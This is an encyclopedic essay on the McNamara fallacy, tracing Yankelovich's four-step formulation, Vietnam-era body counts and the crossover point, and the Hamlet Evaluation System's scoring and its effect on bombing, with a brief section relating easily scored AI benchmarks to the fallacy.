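# The McNamara fallacy and quantification bias as precedents for AI evaluation

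## What the McNamara fallacy is and where the idea came from

The McNamara fallacy, also called the quantitative fallacy, is the error of deciding a question by what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant or unreal. The American social scientist Daniel Yankelovich coined the term in 1971. He named it after Robert McNamara, US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968 and a former president of the Ford Motor Company. Most people meet the term in accounts of the Vietnam War, where American commanders counted enemy dead as a sign of progress. Doctors have since used it to criticise drug trials and the selection of trainees. It is also relevant to the tests that developers and buyers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems, since many of those tests rely on results that are easy to score.

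### The four steps

Yankelovich set out the fallacy in "The New Odds", a speech to a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on 15 October 1971. He described four steps, each worse than the last. The first is to measure whatever is easy to measure, which he called "okay as far as it goes". The second is to disregard what is hard to measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he called "artificial and misleading". He called the third step, presuming that what is hard to measure is not very important, "blindness", and the fourth, saying that it does not exist, "suicide".

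Suppose a school district wants to know whether the children at a primary school are getting a good education, and it judges the school by their average mark in a yearly arithmetic test. The average is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of the thing one wants to know. Using it does little harm as long as reading, writing and other subjects rise and fall with arithmetic. But if the arithmetic average rises by 10 points while the reading average would have fallen by 15 had anyone tested it, the district's report shows an improvement when a district that values the two subjects equally should think less of the school.

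At the second step, the district leaves reading out of the report, or an official who has never heard the children read enters "3 out of 5" to fill the column. The two mistakes are similar, because leaving reading out of a total gives it a weight of zero, which is also a number nobody had a reason to choose. At the third step, the district runs short of money and cuts the reading teacher's hours, because the cut won't lower any figure in the report. At the fourth, parents complain that their children cannot follow a story, and officials reply that there is no evidence of a reading problem, which is true only in the sense that nobody collected any.

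The first two steps concern what goes into the report, while the last two are beliefs about the school. Yankelovich thought people moved easily from the first pair to the second. *The McNamara Fallacy*, an illustrated newsletter post by Jono, quotes his remark that it is "a short, fatal step" from admitting that many intangibles cannot be entered into a computer to proposing that everyone forget about them.

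Yankelovich also gave a one-sentence definition that is broader than the four steps. As reproduced in Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes*, it describes a person who faces a complex problem full of intangibles and decides to measure only the parts that are easy to quantify, either because the other parts are difficult to measure or because the person assumes they cannot matter or do not exist. By this definition, an official who admits that reading matters still commits the fallacy by deciding the school's budget on arithmetic simply because those figures are available. This milder case is probably more common, since few people will openly claim that what they haven't measured does not exist.

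Yankelovich measured public attitudes for a living and did not oppose the use of numbers. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a speech he gave to the same New York club for a finding about public confidence that business balances profit-seeking with service to the public. This confidence averaged 56 per cent in the years up to 1969 but was 29 per cent in 1970. In a 2000 interview with the American broadcaster PBS, he recalled Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan saying that what counts in American politics is what is measured. He added that Moynihan and others had always deplored the lack of social indicators to set beside economists' figures for productivity and unemployment. One answer to the second step, then, is to properly measure what has been neglected.

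### A much-copied text

*Sales Management*, a trade magazine, printed Yankelovich's argument on 15 November 1971 under the title "Interpreting the New Life Styles", and the wording has changed as people have copied it. In the speech, the second step sets aside what people cannot "easily" measure. The magazine's version, as Today in Science History gives it, omits "easily" from the second step but keeps it in the third and fourth. The management writer Tom Peters (2013), in *Models!?*, passes on a version from a book by Jack Bogle, the founder of the investment company Vanguard, that keeps "easily" only in the first step. Yankelovich's speech was about things that people skip because measuring them is troublesome. Reading, for example, can be measured, but it takes an adult, a quiet room and perhaps a quarter of an hour per child. Without "easily" in the later steps, Bogle's version is about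 things that cannot be measured at all, and neglecting those is easier to excuse.

An older copy of Wikipedia's *McNamara fallacy* gives a shorter version of Yankelovich's steps in which "suicide" is the only verdict. This version leaves out that Yankelovich accepted the first step. It also garbles the second step as disregarding whatever cannot easily be measured or expressed as a number, which omits his objection to making up a number.

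The credit also varies. Stavrow's *The McNamara Fallacy* gives the long wording and credits it to a 1972 publication called "Corporate Priorities". Yankelovich may well have used the passage again there, but the speech and the magazine article came first. The date of the speech has a little outside support, because Zornow addressed the same club in New York on the same day (*The Meaning of Marketing*, 1971).

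Sources also disagree about which part of McNamara's career Yankelovich had in mind. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, an article on mine clearance, links the coining of the term mainly to faulty military metrics such as the body count. The older Wikipedia text says the quotation originally referred to McNamara's two months as president of Ford. The evidence favours Ford, but Yankelovich is unlikely to have meant only those two months. Jono reports that Yankelovich described working with the company in McNamara's time and presenting both numerical and descriptive research. When the company assessed the research, it discarded the findings on what small cars meant to people and kept the less significant demographic figures. McNamara had by then been at Ford for years, and its small car, the Falcon, went on sale a year before he became president.

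Yankelovich told his audience that business and government had both justly celebrated McNamara's methods, and that the fallacy threatened many aspects of American life, including marketing. His warning could therefore include the Vietnam War, but accounts that have him explaining an American defeat get the timing wrong, because the war was still going on in October 1971. The safest reading is that his example came from Ford and that the fallacy was named after McNamara because of his later fame.

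A year before Yankelovich, the historian David Hackett Fischer (1970) had named a similar error the "quantitative fallacy" in *Historians' Fallacies*, a book on the logic of historical thought. People now use that name and "McNamara fallacy" interchangeably. It is unclear whether Yankelovich knew the book.

### McNamara's career

McNamara (1916–2009) took a business degree at Harvard in 1939, returned to teach accounting there, and helped to train US Army Air Forces officers in the analytical methods of business. He joined the Air Forces as a captain in 1943 and spent most of the war in their Office of Statistical Control, studying the efficiency of bombers. Crews of the Eighth Air Force were abandoning nearly 20 per cent of their missions. McNamara showed that the main cause was fear, and the commander Curtis LeMay responded by leading missions himself and threatening courts martial. In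 1946 Henry Ford II hired McNamara and nine fellow officers to reform Ford, which was losing money and chaotically run. They brought in modern planning and financial controls, and McNamara had the company use computers to find the most efficient means of production. He promoted the inexpensive Falcon, a 1956 safety package that included seat belts, and a smaller Lincoln, whose sales rose. But he knew little about cars. According to Invention & Technology's *The Outsider*, he horrified Ford's engineers by proposing a sluggish two-speed transmission to save money, and he once suggested building cars in two pieces so that the freshly painted bodies would fit the company's old drying ovens. He became president of Ford in November 1960 and secretary of defense the following January. At the Pentagon he introduced systems analysis, the formal comparison of policies by their costs and effects, from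 which the discipline of policy analysis developed. He left in 1968 to head the World Bank, and later wrote that he regretted some of his decisions on Vietnam.

The bomber study is an example of the first step done well. A count of abandoned missions showed that something was wrong, and McNamara then looked for a cause that the statistics didn't record. At Ford, according to Yankelovich, the people assessing his research had the descriptive findings but discarded them.

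### Neglect and cheating

Writers often mention the McNamara fallacy alongside two laws about what happens when people stand to gain from a number. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure loses its link with the goal once people stand to gain by moving the measure. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a metric counts in real decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it and the more it distorts the situation it was meant to track. Suppose the district ties the head teacher's pay to the arithmetic average. Teachers may drill the children on past papers, so that marks rise faster than skill. The average is then a worse guide to arithmetic skill, as Goodhart's law predicts, although nobody has lied. Campbell's law better describes the damage if a teacher corrects the answer sheets after the children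 have gone home, or if the school drops reading lessons to make room for the drilling.

Both laws concern how people respond to being measured. The McNamara fallacy is a mistake by the person who reads the figures, and either problem can occur alone. Suppose nobody's pay depends on the test, the teachers teach as they always have, and every mark is correct. The district can still cut the reading teacher's hours because reading isn't in the arithmetic report. Now suppose another district also sends inspectors to observe lessons and listen to children read, and gives their reports as much weight as the average test score. The head's bonus depends on that average, and someone alters the answer sheets. This district has a false picture of the children's arithmetic, though it has not ignored anything. Locking up the answer sheets would prevent this, but it would not stop the first district from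 neglecting reading.

The way an organisation uses its data helps predict where people will cheat. Knowledge at Wharton contrasts a police department that uses crime reports for diagnosis, to decide where to send patrol cars, with managers who use measurements to reward and punish, which leads to gaming. The distinction is less useful for predicting what an organisation will neglect, because a department that uses its reports only for diagnosis can still overlook crimes that victims never report.

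### Bad searches and bad tests

The streetlight effect is named after a joke about a man who looks for his keys under a street lamp, even though he says he dropped them somewhere else, because the light is better there. In the district's case, officials might want to know why former pupils struggle at secondary school and search ten years of arithmetic marks because those are the marks on file. This resembles the early part of Yankelovich's slide. But the man in the joke knows his keys are elsewhere, so he has not reached the third or fourth step.

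Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. If the arithmetic test consists of long word problems, a child who reads badly will fail sums that she could otherwise do, and her mark will partly reflect her reading. Better questions would fix this but not the McNamara fallacy, because even a flawless arithmetic test doesn't measure whether children enjoy books or can write a letter. The two problems overlap when the test is given a label that covers more than it measures. If the district publishes the arithmetic average under the heading "quality of education", the test has poor validity as a measure of educational quality, and a reader who trusts the heading will neglect everything else without knowing it.

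Quantification bias, the tendency to give a consideration more weight because it is expressed as a number, is a separate problem. It can affect a district that reads the inspectors' reports but still bases its decision on the average.

### Benchmarks and automatic grading

In AI, the counterpart of the arithmetic test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside evaluators use to compare AI systems. The set is fixed so that two systems, or one system before and after a change, face the same tasks. The score is often the share of tasks a system gets right. Many benchmarks consist of tasks that a program can grade without human judgment. For a multiple-choice question, the program compares the system's answer with a stored key. For a programming task, it runs the system's code against a set of tests. For example, a sorting function given 3, 1 and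 2 must return 1, 2 and 3. The task typically counts as solved only if every test passes. Grading even thousands of answers this way takes little work, and the same answer normally gets the same grade each time. A district might choose an arithmetic test for much the same reasons. Advice to a worried patient or a summary of a long legal dispute has no such key. Someone competent has to read it, which takes time, and two competent readers may disagree. Even for code, passing every test doesn't show whether another programmer could understand the work and safely change it a year later.

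## Counting enemy dead as a measure of progress in Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam also wanted a result they could count. In a conventional war, a general can show progress on a map by the cities taken and the distance the front line has moved. The war in South Vietnam had no front line. The United States was defending the government in Saigon against the National Liberation Front, a communist-led movement whose fighters Americans called the Viet Cong, and against regular troops from North Vietnam. These forces could leave a district when a large American unit arrived and return when it left. The historian Edwin Moïse, in *The War in Numbers*, thinks heavy reliance on statistics was perhaps inevitable in such a war. McNamara encouraged it, but military briefings remained full of figures long after he left the Pentagon.

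In the early 1960s, officials paid most attention to two ratios, one comparing the two sides' losses of men and the other their losses of weapons. McNamara wanted the figures to show success. In October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics he trusted to argue that the war was going badly, and he asked the secretary of state to make sure the bureau never did so again. By December he had come to agree with the bureau and stopped pressing for favourable numbers.

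After large American combat units arrived in 1965, the most important figures were each side's strength and losses. These included the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported after a fight. It was one of more than 180 metrics that the American command received, according to *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* (Askonas, 2017). *Are We Winning* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014) lists it as one of three main models for assessing the war, along with the Hamlet Evaluation System, which rated conditions in villages, and a series of reports by Pentagon analysts.

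### The crossover point

Washington never allowed the Army to launch a large ground invasion of North Vietnam or Laos. Commanders therefore placed much of their hope in attrition, which means wearing an army down by inflicting losses faster than it can replace them. The point at which losses overtake replacements was known as the crossover point. As an inequality, the condition is

L > R

where L is the number of fighters the enemy loses in a given period, such as a week, and R is the number it gains. If the enemy loses 3,000 a week and gains 2,500, its army shrinks by 500 a week. If it loses 3,000 and gains 3,500, its army grows by 500, however many battles the Americans win.

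Written out in more detail, the inequality becomes

B + wB + P > S + N

| Term | Meaning | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| B | Enemy dead on the battlefield | Reports from units in the field |
| w | Extra losses from wounds, as a share of B | An assumption: 0.28, later 0.35 |
| P | Prisoners | Direct counts |
| S | New recruits in South Vietnam | Estimates |
| N | Troops arriving from North Vietnam | Estimates, often late |

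Only B and P were counts. Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), the American headquarters in Saigon, assumed that for every 100 known dead, another 28 fighters would die of their wounds or be permanently disabled. By 1967 it had raised this figure to 35. Some allowance was reasonable, but a fixed rate could not show whether enemy medical care was improving or a particular battle had left many wounded.

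The inequality leaves out two further assumptions. One was that the United States could raise B by sending more troops and mounting more operations. The other was that communist leaders would give up once their army had shrunk far enough.

Officials disagreed about whether the enemy had reached the crossover point. McNamara (1966), in *Actions Recommended for Vietnam*, a draft memorandum to President Lyndon Johnson, saw no reasonable way to end the war soon and judged that enemy morale had not broken. Another extract from the memorandum, in *Key Texts From Pentagon's Vietnam Study*, adds that the enemy could apparently more than replace his losses. But Robert Komer, a White House adviser, suspected in a forecast for 1967–68 that American and allied forces were already removing enemy fighters faster than the enemy could add them. His forecast appears in *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*,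 a volume of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war. The same history calls the rate of infiltration from the North the great uncertainty, and nobody could be sure of R without knowing that rate.

### From the battlefield to Washington

Body counts came first from the officers who had just fought. Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded American forces in the 1991 war against Iraq, had led a battalion in Vietnam. Moïse quotes him recalling that callers would ask over the radio for his body count after a battle. When he said he didn't know, they told him to make one up, and eventually he would say 250 to get rid of them.

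Officers also had personal reasons to report a high number. A low count harmed their chances of promotion, according to Moïse, and some officers counted civilians killed in the crossfire as enemy troops. Askonas adds that officers generally held a field command for only six or twelve months. That was too short to show much progress in rural construction or in building support for the government, but an officer could raise the body count in that time by seeking out fights.

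Operation Speedy Express is perhaps the worst example. The 9th Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, reported 10,899 enemy dead and 2,579 prisoners but only 748 captured weapons, or about one weapon for every 15 bodies. Survivors may have carried some weapons away, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that nearly all the dead were armed fighters. Officials in charge of pacification, the effort to secure the countryside and win over its people, were furious about the damage to their work, but Ewell's superiors promoted him.

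Headquarters increased the counts that units reported to allow for wounded enemy soldiers. At the later rate of about 35 percent, an invented count of 250 would become about 338 losses.

MACV also had to tell Washington how many enemy fighters remained. These figures offered another way to test the crossover claim, because an army that loses more people than it gains must shrink. But the estimates were poor. The one for guerrillas and militia rose to 112,760 in May 1966 and stayed at exactly that number until October 1967. Moïse thinks such figures were based on so little study that they hardly deserved to be called guesses. They are an example of the arbitrary numbers in Yankelovich's second step.

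In May 1967 MACV's intelligence chief, Major General Joseph McChristian, was ready to issue corrected figures that would have raised the estimate for guerrillas and militia by more than 50 per cent and roughly doubled the one for political workers. General William Westmoreland, who commanded MACV, worried about how the press, Congress and the president would react, and he blocked the change. The official total was then 297,000. In talks with the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) that summer, even the lowest figures MACV's analysts could argue for implied a total well over 400,000. MACV then stopped counting the militia and political workers, though they were still there, and the total fell from 295,840 in September to 235,852 in October.

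In his review of 1967, quoted in the Pentagon Papers' *Part IV C 6 c*, Westmoreland reported that the enemy had significant problems with recruitment and morale. On 31 January 1968, as communist forces began the nationwide attacks known as the Tet Offensive, his command, MACV, listed 55,744 men in North Vietnamese units in the South. By July, it had raised its figure for that January to 93,501.

Officials in Washington knew that the body count was too high. In their account of late 1966, the Pentagon Papers acknowledge that reports had always overstated enemy losses but describe the bias as "reasonably consistent", so a rising count still meant something. This is a fair defence of using the count to track a trend, because if every report is 30 per cent too high, a doubled count still means that deaths have doubled. But the crossover point, where losses exceed replacements, depends on the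 actual level of losses. If the enemy gains 2,500 fighters a week and reported losses of 3,000 are 30 per cent too high, true losses are only about 2,300, so the enemy force is growing even though the reports suggest it is shrinking.

### What the generals said afterwards

The US Army War College's *Study on Military Professionalism* (1970) examined Army officers' standards while the war was still going on. Four years later Douglas Kinnard, a retired brigadier general and professor of political science, sent an anonymous 60-item questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972. Frank Jones, in *Post-War Truth Telling*, reports that 64 per cent completed it. Of these, 61 per cent said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55 per cent called the kill ratio, the ratio of enemy to friendly dead, a misleading way to estimate progress. Individual comments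 were harsher: one general, quoted in History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, wrote that many commanders had made false reports to avoid losing their commands.

The survey shows that many senior officers distrusted the count. Their answers are more credible because they reflected badly on the generals' own commands. But 61 per cent of the replies amounts to about 68 men, or roughly two-fifths of those Kinnard approached, and the generals who did not reply may have thought differently. The answer "often inflated" also does not show how far the national total was from the true number.

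### How wrong was the total?

Moïse and Askonas both accept that officers lied about the count, but doubt that the overall figure was far too high. Moïse argues that many deaths went uncounted. The Americans used artillery and air strikes on a huge scale and could seldom inspect the ground afterwards, disease must have killed many communist soldiers, and communist units often carried off their dead. He thinks fewer than half of all communist military deaths happened where American or South Vietnamese troops had a chance to count the bodies. In his view, the uncounted dead at least roughly balanced the invented ones.

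Askonas, who takes much of his account from Greg Daddis's book *No Sure Victory*, compares the American estimates with what is now known about North Vietnamese casualties and concludes that the estimates were probably off by no more than 15 or 20 per cent. But his explanation is hard to reconcile with Moïse's. Askonas says that the largest share of the count came from artillery and bombing, where assessments were more careful and conservative than those of small patrols, whereas Moïse treats bombing as a major source of uncounted deaths. The Army staff's comments from 1967 give Moïse some support, since they describe how hard it was to assess casualties accurately when a patrol called in a bombardment from a distance. Askonas and Moïse may well be right about the total, but their conflicting explanations make their agreement weaker evidence for it.

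Even if the errors cancelled out nationally, they did not cancel out for each unit. Suppose a battalion kills 40 enemy soldiers and reports 100, while aircraft kill 60 whom nobody counts. The national total is correct, but the battalion commander gets credit for 60 deaths he made up, and anyone who compares infantry operations with air strikes will overrate the infantry and underrate the air strikes. A correct total can also hide dead villagers whom a unit listed as soldiers.

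If the total count of enemy dead was roughly right, though, honest reporting would not have saved the strategy. Askonas thinks American leaders went wrong by vastly underestimating how many casualties the enemy would accept and how well it could limit them by refusing to fight.

### Who started the fighting

The Pentagon's own Systems Analysis Office made much the same criticism during the war. Its analysts, who worked in the quantitative style McNamara had brought to the department, published "The Strategy of Attrition" in May 1967. Thayer (1975) reprinted the paper with the office's later work in *A Systems Analysis View of the Vietnam War 1965-1972*. The analysts reasoned that an enemy who can choose when to fight can also choose, within limits, how many men to lose, so they set out to learn who had started the fighting.

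S.L.A. Marshall and F.J. West compiled detailed accounts of 56 fights from 1966, each involving at least a platoon. In 37 of them, or 66 per cent, enemy forces ambushed a moving American unit, attacked an American defensive position or opened fire as troops landed by helicopter. In another seven, the Americans were advancing but ran into a hidden force that surprised their commander. The enemy therefore had the advantage of surprise in 44 of the 56 fights. Only five began with an American ambush.

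The analysts then read the official reports on 77 American operations from the same year. The reports claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured, but their written accounts explained how only 3,600 of those losses, or 38 per cent, happened. The rest had either no description or one too vague to use. The analysts could identify who had sought the fight for 3,215 of the explained losses, and the enemy had sought it in 62 per cent of these. A separate Army study of battles in late 1965 and early 1966 found that the enemy had started 88 per cent of them.

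The sample of 56 fights was small, and people who write up battles may prefer the dramatic ones. The office tried again in May 1969 with 68 fights that Army historians had recorded between October 1966 and May 1968. It found that the enemy had started 68 per cent of them, and that those accounted for 77 per cent of enemy deaths. The analysts admitted that the battles in their sample were larger than usual.

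A September 1968 paper used a different method, comparing monthly deaths with each side's activity from January 1966 to June 1968. If the Americans controlled the pace of the war, deaths on both sides should have risen in months when they and their allies mounted more operations; if the enemy controlled it, deaths should have followed enemy attacks. The paper found that the rate of enemy attacks accounted for about 84 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths and 87 per cent of the variation in American combat deaths. The number of large allied operations had almost no relationship with either, though the number of days allied battalions spent on operations had a moderate one.

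The Army staff objected that the comparison was unfair because an enemy attack is a single event, while an allied operation might include a dozen separate fights and still count as one. The staff also denied that control over casualties amounts to military initiative, since a side that uses that control mainly to avoid battle is only keeping itself in the field. The analysts replied that this view suited a war like the one in Korea. They thought the enemy in Vietnam was trying to outlast the United States and needed only to stay in the field to do so.

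The objection about unlike units is a good one, and the office's follow-up of January 1970 gives another reason for caution. Before 1968, enemy attacks accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths and 63 per cent of the variation in American deaths, so the exceptionally heavy fighting of early 1968 had made the original result look stronger. After June 1968, enemy attacks accounted for only 22 per cent of the variation in American deaths, while allied operations that made contact with the enemy accounted for 66 per cent of the variation in enemy deaths, up from 5 per cent before 1968. The analysts thought the initiative might be passing to the Americans. The case against attrition is therefore strongest for the years up to mid-1968, when American leaders were relying on it most.

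### Working through the numbers

Alain Enthoven, who ran the Systems Analysis Office, used the argument against MACV's request for up to 200,000 more American troops, which would have brought the total to about 670,000. In a draft memorandum of 1 May 1967, which the Pentagon Papers reproduce, Enthoven began with the most optimistic case. The extra troops would raise enemy losses to about 3,700 a week, some 400 more than the enemy could stand, which implies that the enemy could replace about 3,300 a week. In theory, Enthoven wrote, the Americans would then wipe out the enemy in ten years.

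| Case | Enemy losses per week | Compared with 3,300 replacements |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 more Americans, favourable kill ratio continues | 3,700 | 400 above |
| Same troops, kill ratio returns to its 1966 average | about 2,100 | 1,200 below |
| Enemy limits its losses by avoiding battle | about 2,000 | 1,300 below |

A shortfall of 400 a week adds up to 208,000 people over ten years, well below MACV's official figure for enemy strength. At that rate, it would take about 14 years to eliminate 297,000 people and more than 19 to eliminate 400,000.

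The optimistic case also depended on enemy losses rising in proportion to American strength, and on the unusually favourable kill ratio of early 1967 lasting. Between the first and last quarters of 1966, American forces grew by 23 per cent but enemy losses grew by only 13 per cent. At the average kill ratio for 1966, the enemy would lose less than two-thirds of what it could replace, even with the extra 200,000 American troops.

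The dispute over accuracy matters here too, because if the count behind the 3,700 was 15 per cent too high, true losses in the optimistic case would be about 3,200 a week, and the enemy could still replace them. That error would be larger than the margin by which the plan needed losses to exceed replacements, even though it seems tolerable in a history of the war.

Enthoven's most important objection was that the enemy could control its own losses. He wrote that enemy forces had fired first in more than 90 per cent of company-sized fights, and that their choices about whether to fight had made their losses rise in early 1967 and fall since. They could probably hold losses to about 2,000 a week whatever the size of the American force. He suspected that they were aiming for a level low enough to sustain indefinitely but high enough to tempt Washington into sending more troops, until the American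 public turned against the war. If so, the enemy's plan could be working even when the body count was high.

### What became of the findings

The office circulated this analysis in its monthly report, sending about 350 copies to readers who included the White House, the CIA and commanders in Saigon. According to the Pentagon Papers, McNamara was already thinking something similar when Enthoven brought him the memorandum, and he asked for more detail on the enemy's control over fighting and casualties.

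Arguments like Enthoven's probably helped to limit the number of American troops in Vietnam, which peaked at 543,000 in April 1969, well short of the 670,000 that MACV had wanted. But the Pentagon Papers describe the 1967 decision as a compromise that meant "slightly more of the same". It limited the number of troops but did not replace the strategy.

In *The Unchangeable War* (1970), Brian Jenkins, who had served in Vietnam as a Special Forces captain and later joined a planning group at MACV, tried to explain why so little had changed. He considered it well established that the enemy usually decided when to fight, and that this defeated any strategy of attrition. But the Army measured its success by its operations, and by that standard it was winning. It had never clearly defined the final victory its operations were supposed to bring, so nobody could measure progress towards it. Officers'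 concern for their careers also discouraged change. Creighton Abrams, who succeeded Westmoreland, tried to shift attention from killing enemy troops to protecting the population, but his officers knew that commanders were still judged mainly by the number of enemy dead.

McNamara himself bears more of the blame in a well-known anecdote told by Edward Lansdale, an Air Force officer and counterinsurgency adviser. Lansdale said that in the early 1960s he looked over McNamara's list of things to measure and warned him that it lacked an "x-factor", the feelings of the Vietnamese people. He was recalling the conversation later, so the story is weak evidence of what McNamara thought at the time. McNamara did discuss enemy morale in his October 1966 memorandum, though that is different from villagers' loyalties.

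The analysts, too, still judged tactics mainly by the number of enemy dead. In June 1967, a month after "The Strategy of Attrition", the Systems Analysis Office compared large sweeps with small, hidden patrols that called in artillery and air strikes. Marine patrols of this kind reported 36 enemy killed or captured for each man they lost, against 6.7 in conventional operations. The analysts estimated that wider use of small units could raise enemy losses by at least 40 per cent. This time the Army staff replied that attrition was not a conclusive measure of progress, and that better measures were the security of the population, control of the roads and waterways, and the total effect of operations on the enemy.

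## Turning judgments into a score: the Hamlet Evaluation System

The Army staff preferred the security of the population to enemy dead as a measure of progress, but security is hard to count. In 1967 the United States and South Vietnam began to rate it every month, hamlet by hamlet, through the Hamlet Evaluation System (HES). A hamlet is a small rural settlement, and several make up a village. The HES illustrates the second half of Yankelovich's second step, in which people give a number to something they cannot easily measure. It is a more mixed case than the body count, because its managers tried hard to improve it and much of the information they collected was useful.

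### From letter grades to 169 questions

In the first version, an American district adviser gave each hamlet a grade from A, the most secure, to E, the least. The system had six main factors, each with its own indicator, and covered 11,000 to 13,000 hamlets a month. Analysts combined the results into a single "overall pacification number" for senior defence officials. Mushen and Schroden object that the scores could be highly arbitrary and left no room for local circumstances. For example, an adviser who relies mainly on the absence of fighting will give the same grade to a hamlet that is quiet because the government protects it and one that is quiet because the insurgents already control it.

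The grades also depended on who gave them. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reports that two studies in 1968 found that the grades did not always match conditions on the ground. The United States then hired a defence consulting firm to design an objective replacement. From July 1969, advisers and their subordinates answered 169 monthly and quarterly questions about security, politics and economics. They worked with South Vietnamese officials, who visited hamlets and interviewed residents. A mainframe computer turned the answers into a rating from 1 (very insecure) to 5 (very secure).

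The designers sorted most of the questions into 19 groups, called submodels. For each submodel, the program began by giving a hamlet an equal chance, 20 per cent, of belonging to each of the five classes from A to E. It then revised those chances after every answer, using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence:

P(class | answer) = P(answer | class) × P(class) / P(answer)

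Here P(answer | class) is the chance that a hamlet of a given class would produce that answer. Suppose one question asks whether armed insurgents entered the hamlet this month, and another asks whether the hamlet chief sleeps there at night. The adviser answers "no" to both. With invented chances, the calculation looks like this:

| Class | Points | Chance of "no" to insurgents entering | Probability after that answer | Chance of "no" to chief sleeping there | Probability after both answers |
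|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| B | 4 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| D | 2 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| E | 1 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

The program multiplied each class's points by its probability and added up the results. The hamlet scores 3.80 after the first answer and 2.97 after both, which rounds to 3. The program then merged the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, until one was left. When it merged two, it took their average and rounded down.

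The rating therefore depended heavily on the chances in the tables. For at least one submodel, these came from a survey of military officers, who were told they would be helping to design a "Bayesian processor". Their estimates varied widely. The designers threw out any more than two standard deviations from the mean and averaged the rest. Averaging produced exact figures but didn't resolve the officers' disagreement about what the answers meant. The same question could also have different chances in different submodels.

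The new system had the advantage that two advisers who gave the same answers now got the same rating. But it still relied on judgment, much of which had moved from the adviser's grade to the probability tables, kept secret even from the people collecting the data.

### What rounding destroys

In a simplified, invented example, a single submodel decides the ratings of three hamlets, which score 1.51, 2.49 and 2.51. After rounding, the first two are rated 2, or D, and the third is rated 3, or C. A planner who sees only the ratings will think the third hamlet is a whole class safer than the second, even though the answers behind their scores might differ only in whether one market opened on a particular day. The planner will also see no difference between the first two hamlets, even though the first scored almost a full point lower.

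Merging the submodels made the rounding error worse. Suppose a hamlet scores 4.49 on one submodel and 3.49 on another. These round to 4 and 3, their average is 3.5, and the program rounds that down to 3, even though the unrounded average is 3.99. A hamlet that scores 2.51 on both submodels also gets a 3.

Dell and Querubin explain in an article for the economics site VoxEU that the computers of the time were too limited to save or print the continuous scores, so Air Force planners saw only whole numbers.

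### Hamlets on either side of a line

Commanders used the ratings to help decide where to bomb. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam were not responses to fresh intelligence. Commanders planned most of these in advance under a quota, and they considered a hamlet's rating along with the aims of the military region, the safety of friendly forces, the position of combat battalions and enemy movements. Until 1968, planners had to answer a detailed set of questions before assigning an aircraft to a mission, but the military shortened this procedure as the air war grew.

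Dell and Querubin wanted to know how the bombing affected the places it hit. Planners may have aimed at places where the insurgency was already growing, so comparing bombed hamlets with others would be misleading. Dell and Querubin instead used the rounding to compare hamlets just above and just below a cut-off, which should be almost identical apart from the rating that planners saw. If planners bombed the lower-rated hamlets more often, any later difference between the two groups probably resulted from the bombing.

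To make this comparison, Dell and Querubin had to reconstruct the scores, which the mainframe had not saved. The advisers' answers survived on computer tapes because of a subpoena in a lawsuit involving IBM, and the probability tables were in uncatalogued papers at Fort McNair in Washington. Dell and Querubin then calculated how far each hamlet's score was from the nearest cut-off. Their sample had about 12,200 observations and included each hamlet only the first time its score came close to a cut-off.

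In the quarter after the rating, being just below a cut-off raised the share of months with air or artillery strikes near inhabited areas by 5.4 percentage points. The average was 28 per cent. The size of the difference depended on the cut-off:

| Cut-off | Share of observations near it | Monthly chance of a strike just above | Monthly chance just below |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 35% | about 5% | 10% |
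| B–C | 46% | about 25% | 30% |
| C–D | 16% | about 50% | about 50% |
| D–E | 3% | about 55% | nearly 75% |

The invented hamlets at 2.49 and 2.51 lie on either side of the C–D cut-off, the only one where the rating seems to have made no difference to the bombing. The evidence that ratings affected bombing comes mostly from the two higher cut-offs, where planners seem to have given the better-rated hamlet the benefit of the doubt.

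The study's best check comes from 1969, when the new system was in a pilot phase and nobody sent the computer's ratings to planners. If hamlets just below a cut-off had some other feature that attracted bombs, planners should have hit them more often than hamlets just above it that year too, but they did not. The two groups had also suffered similar numbers of insurgent attacks since 1964. Dell and Querubin found no immediate difference between the groups in ground troop movements, naval attacks or the presence of development teams after the military began to circulate the ratings. This supports their view that air strikes explain what happened next.

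### What the bombing did

Dell and Querubin express their main results as the difference between no bombing at all and the average amount from the time of the rating until American forces withdrew:

| Outcome | Sample average | Estimated effect of average bombing |
|---|---|---|
| Local guerrilla squad in the village | 38% | 27 points more likely |
| Insurgent political cadres active | 25% | 25 points more likely |
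| Insurgent attack on local forces, officials or civilians | 16% | 9 points more likely |
| Local government systematically collects taxes | 70% | 25 points less likely |
| All village committee posts filled | 84% | 21 points less likely |
| Access to a primary school | 88% | 16 points less likely |
| Households active in civic organisations | 29% | 13 points lower |

The squads' members came from the village, so a rise in local squads means that more villagers had joined the insurgency, whereas a rise in full-time units might only mean that fighters had moved in from elsewhere. Neighbouring areas did not become safer either, and where bombing affected them, it tended to make them worse too. Grievances against the government are a likely explanation, because in interviews with prisoners and defectors, volunteers for the insurgency reported them more often than people whom the insurgents had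 forced to join.

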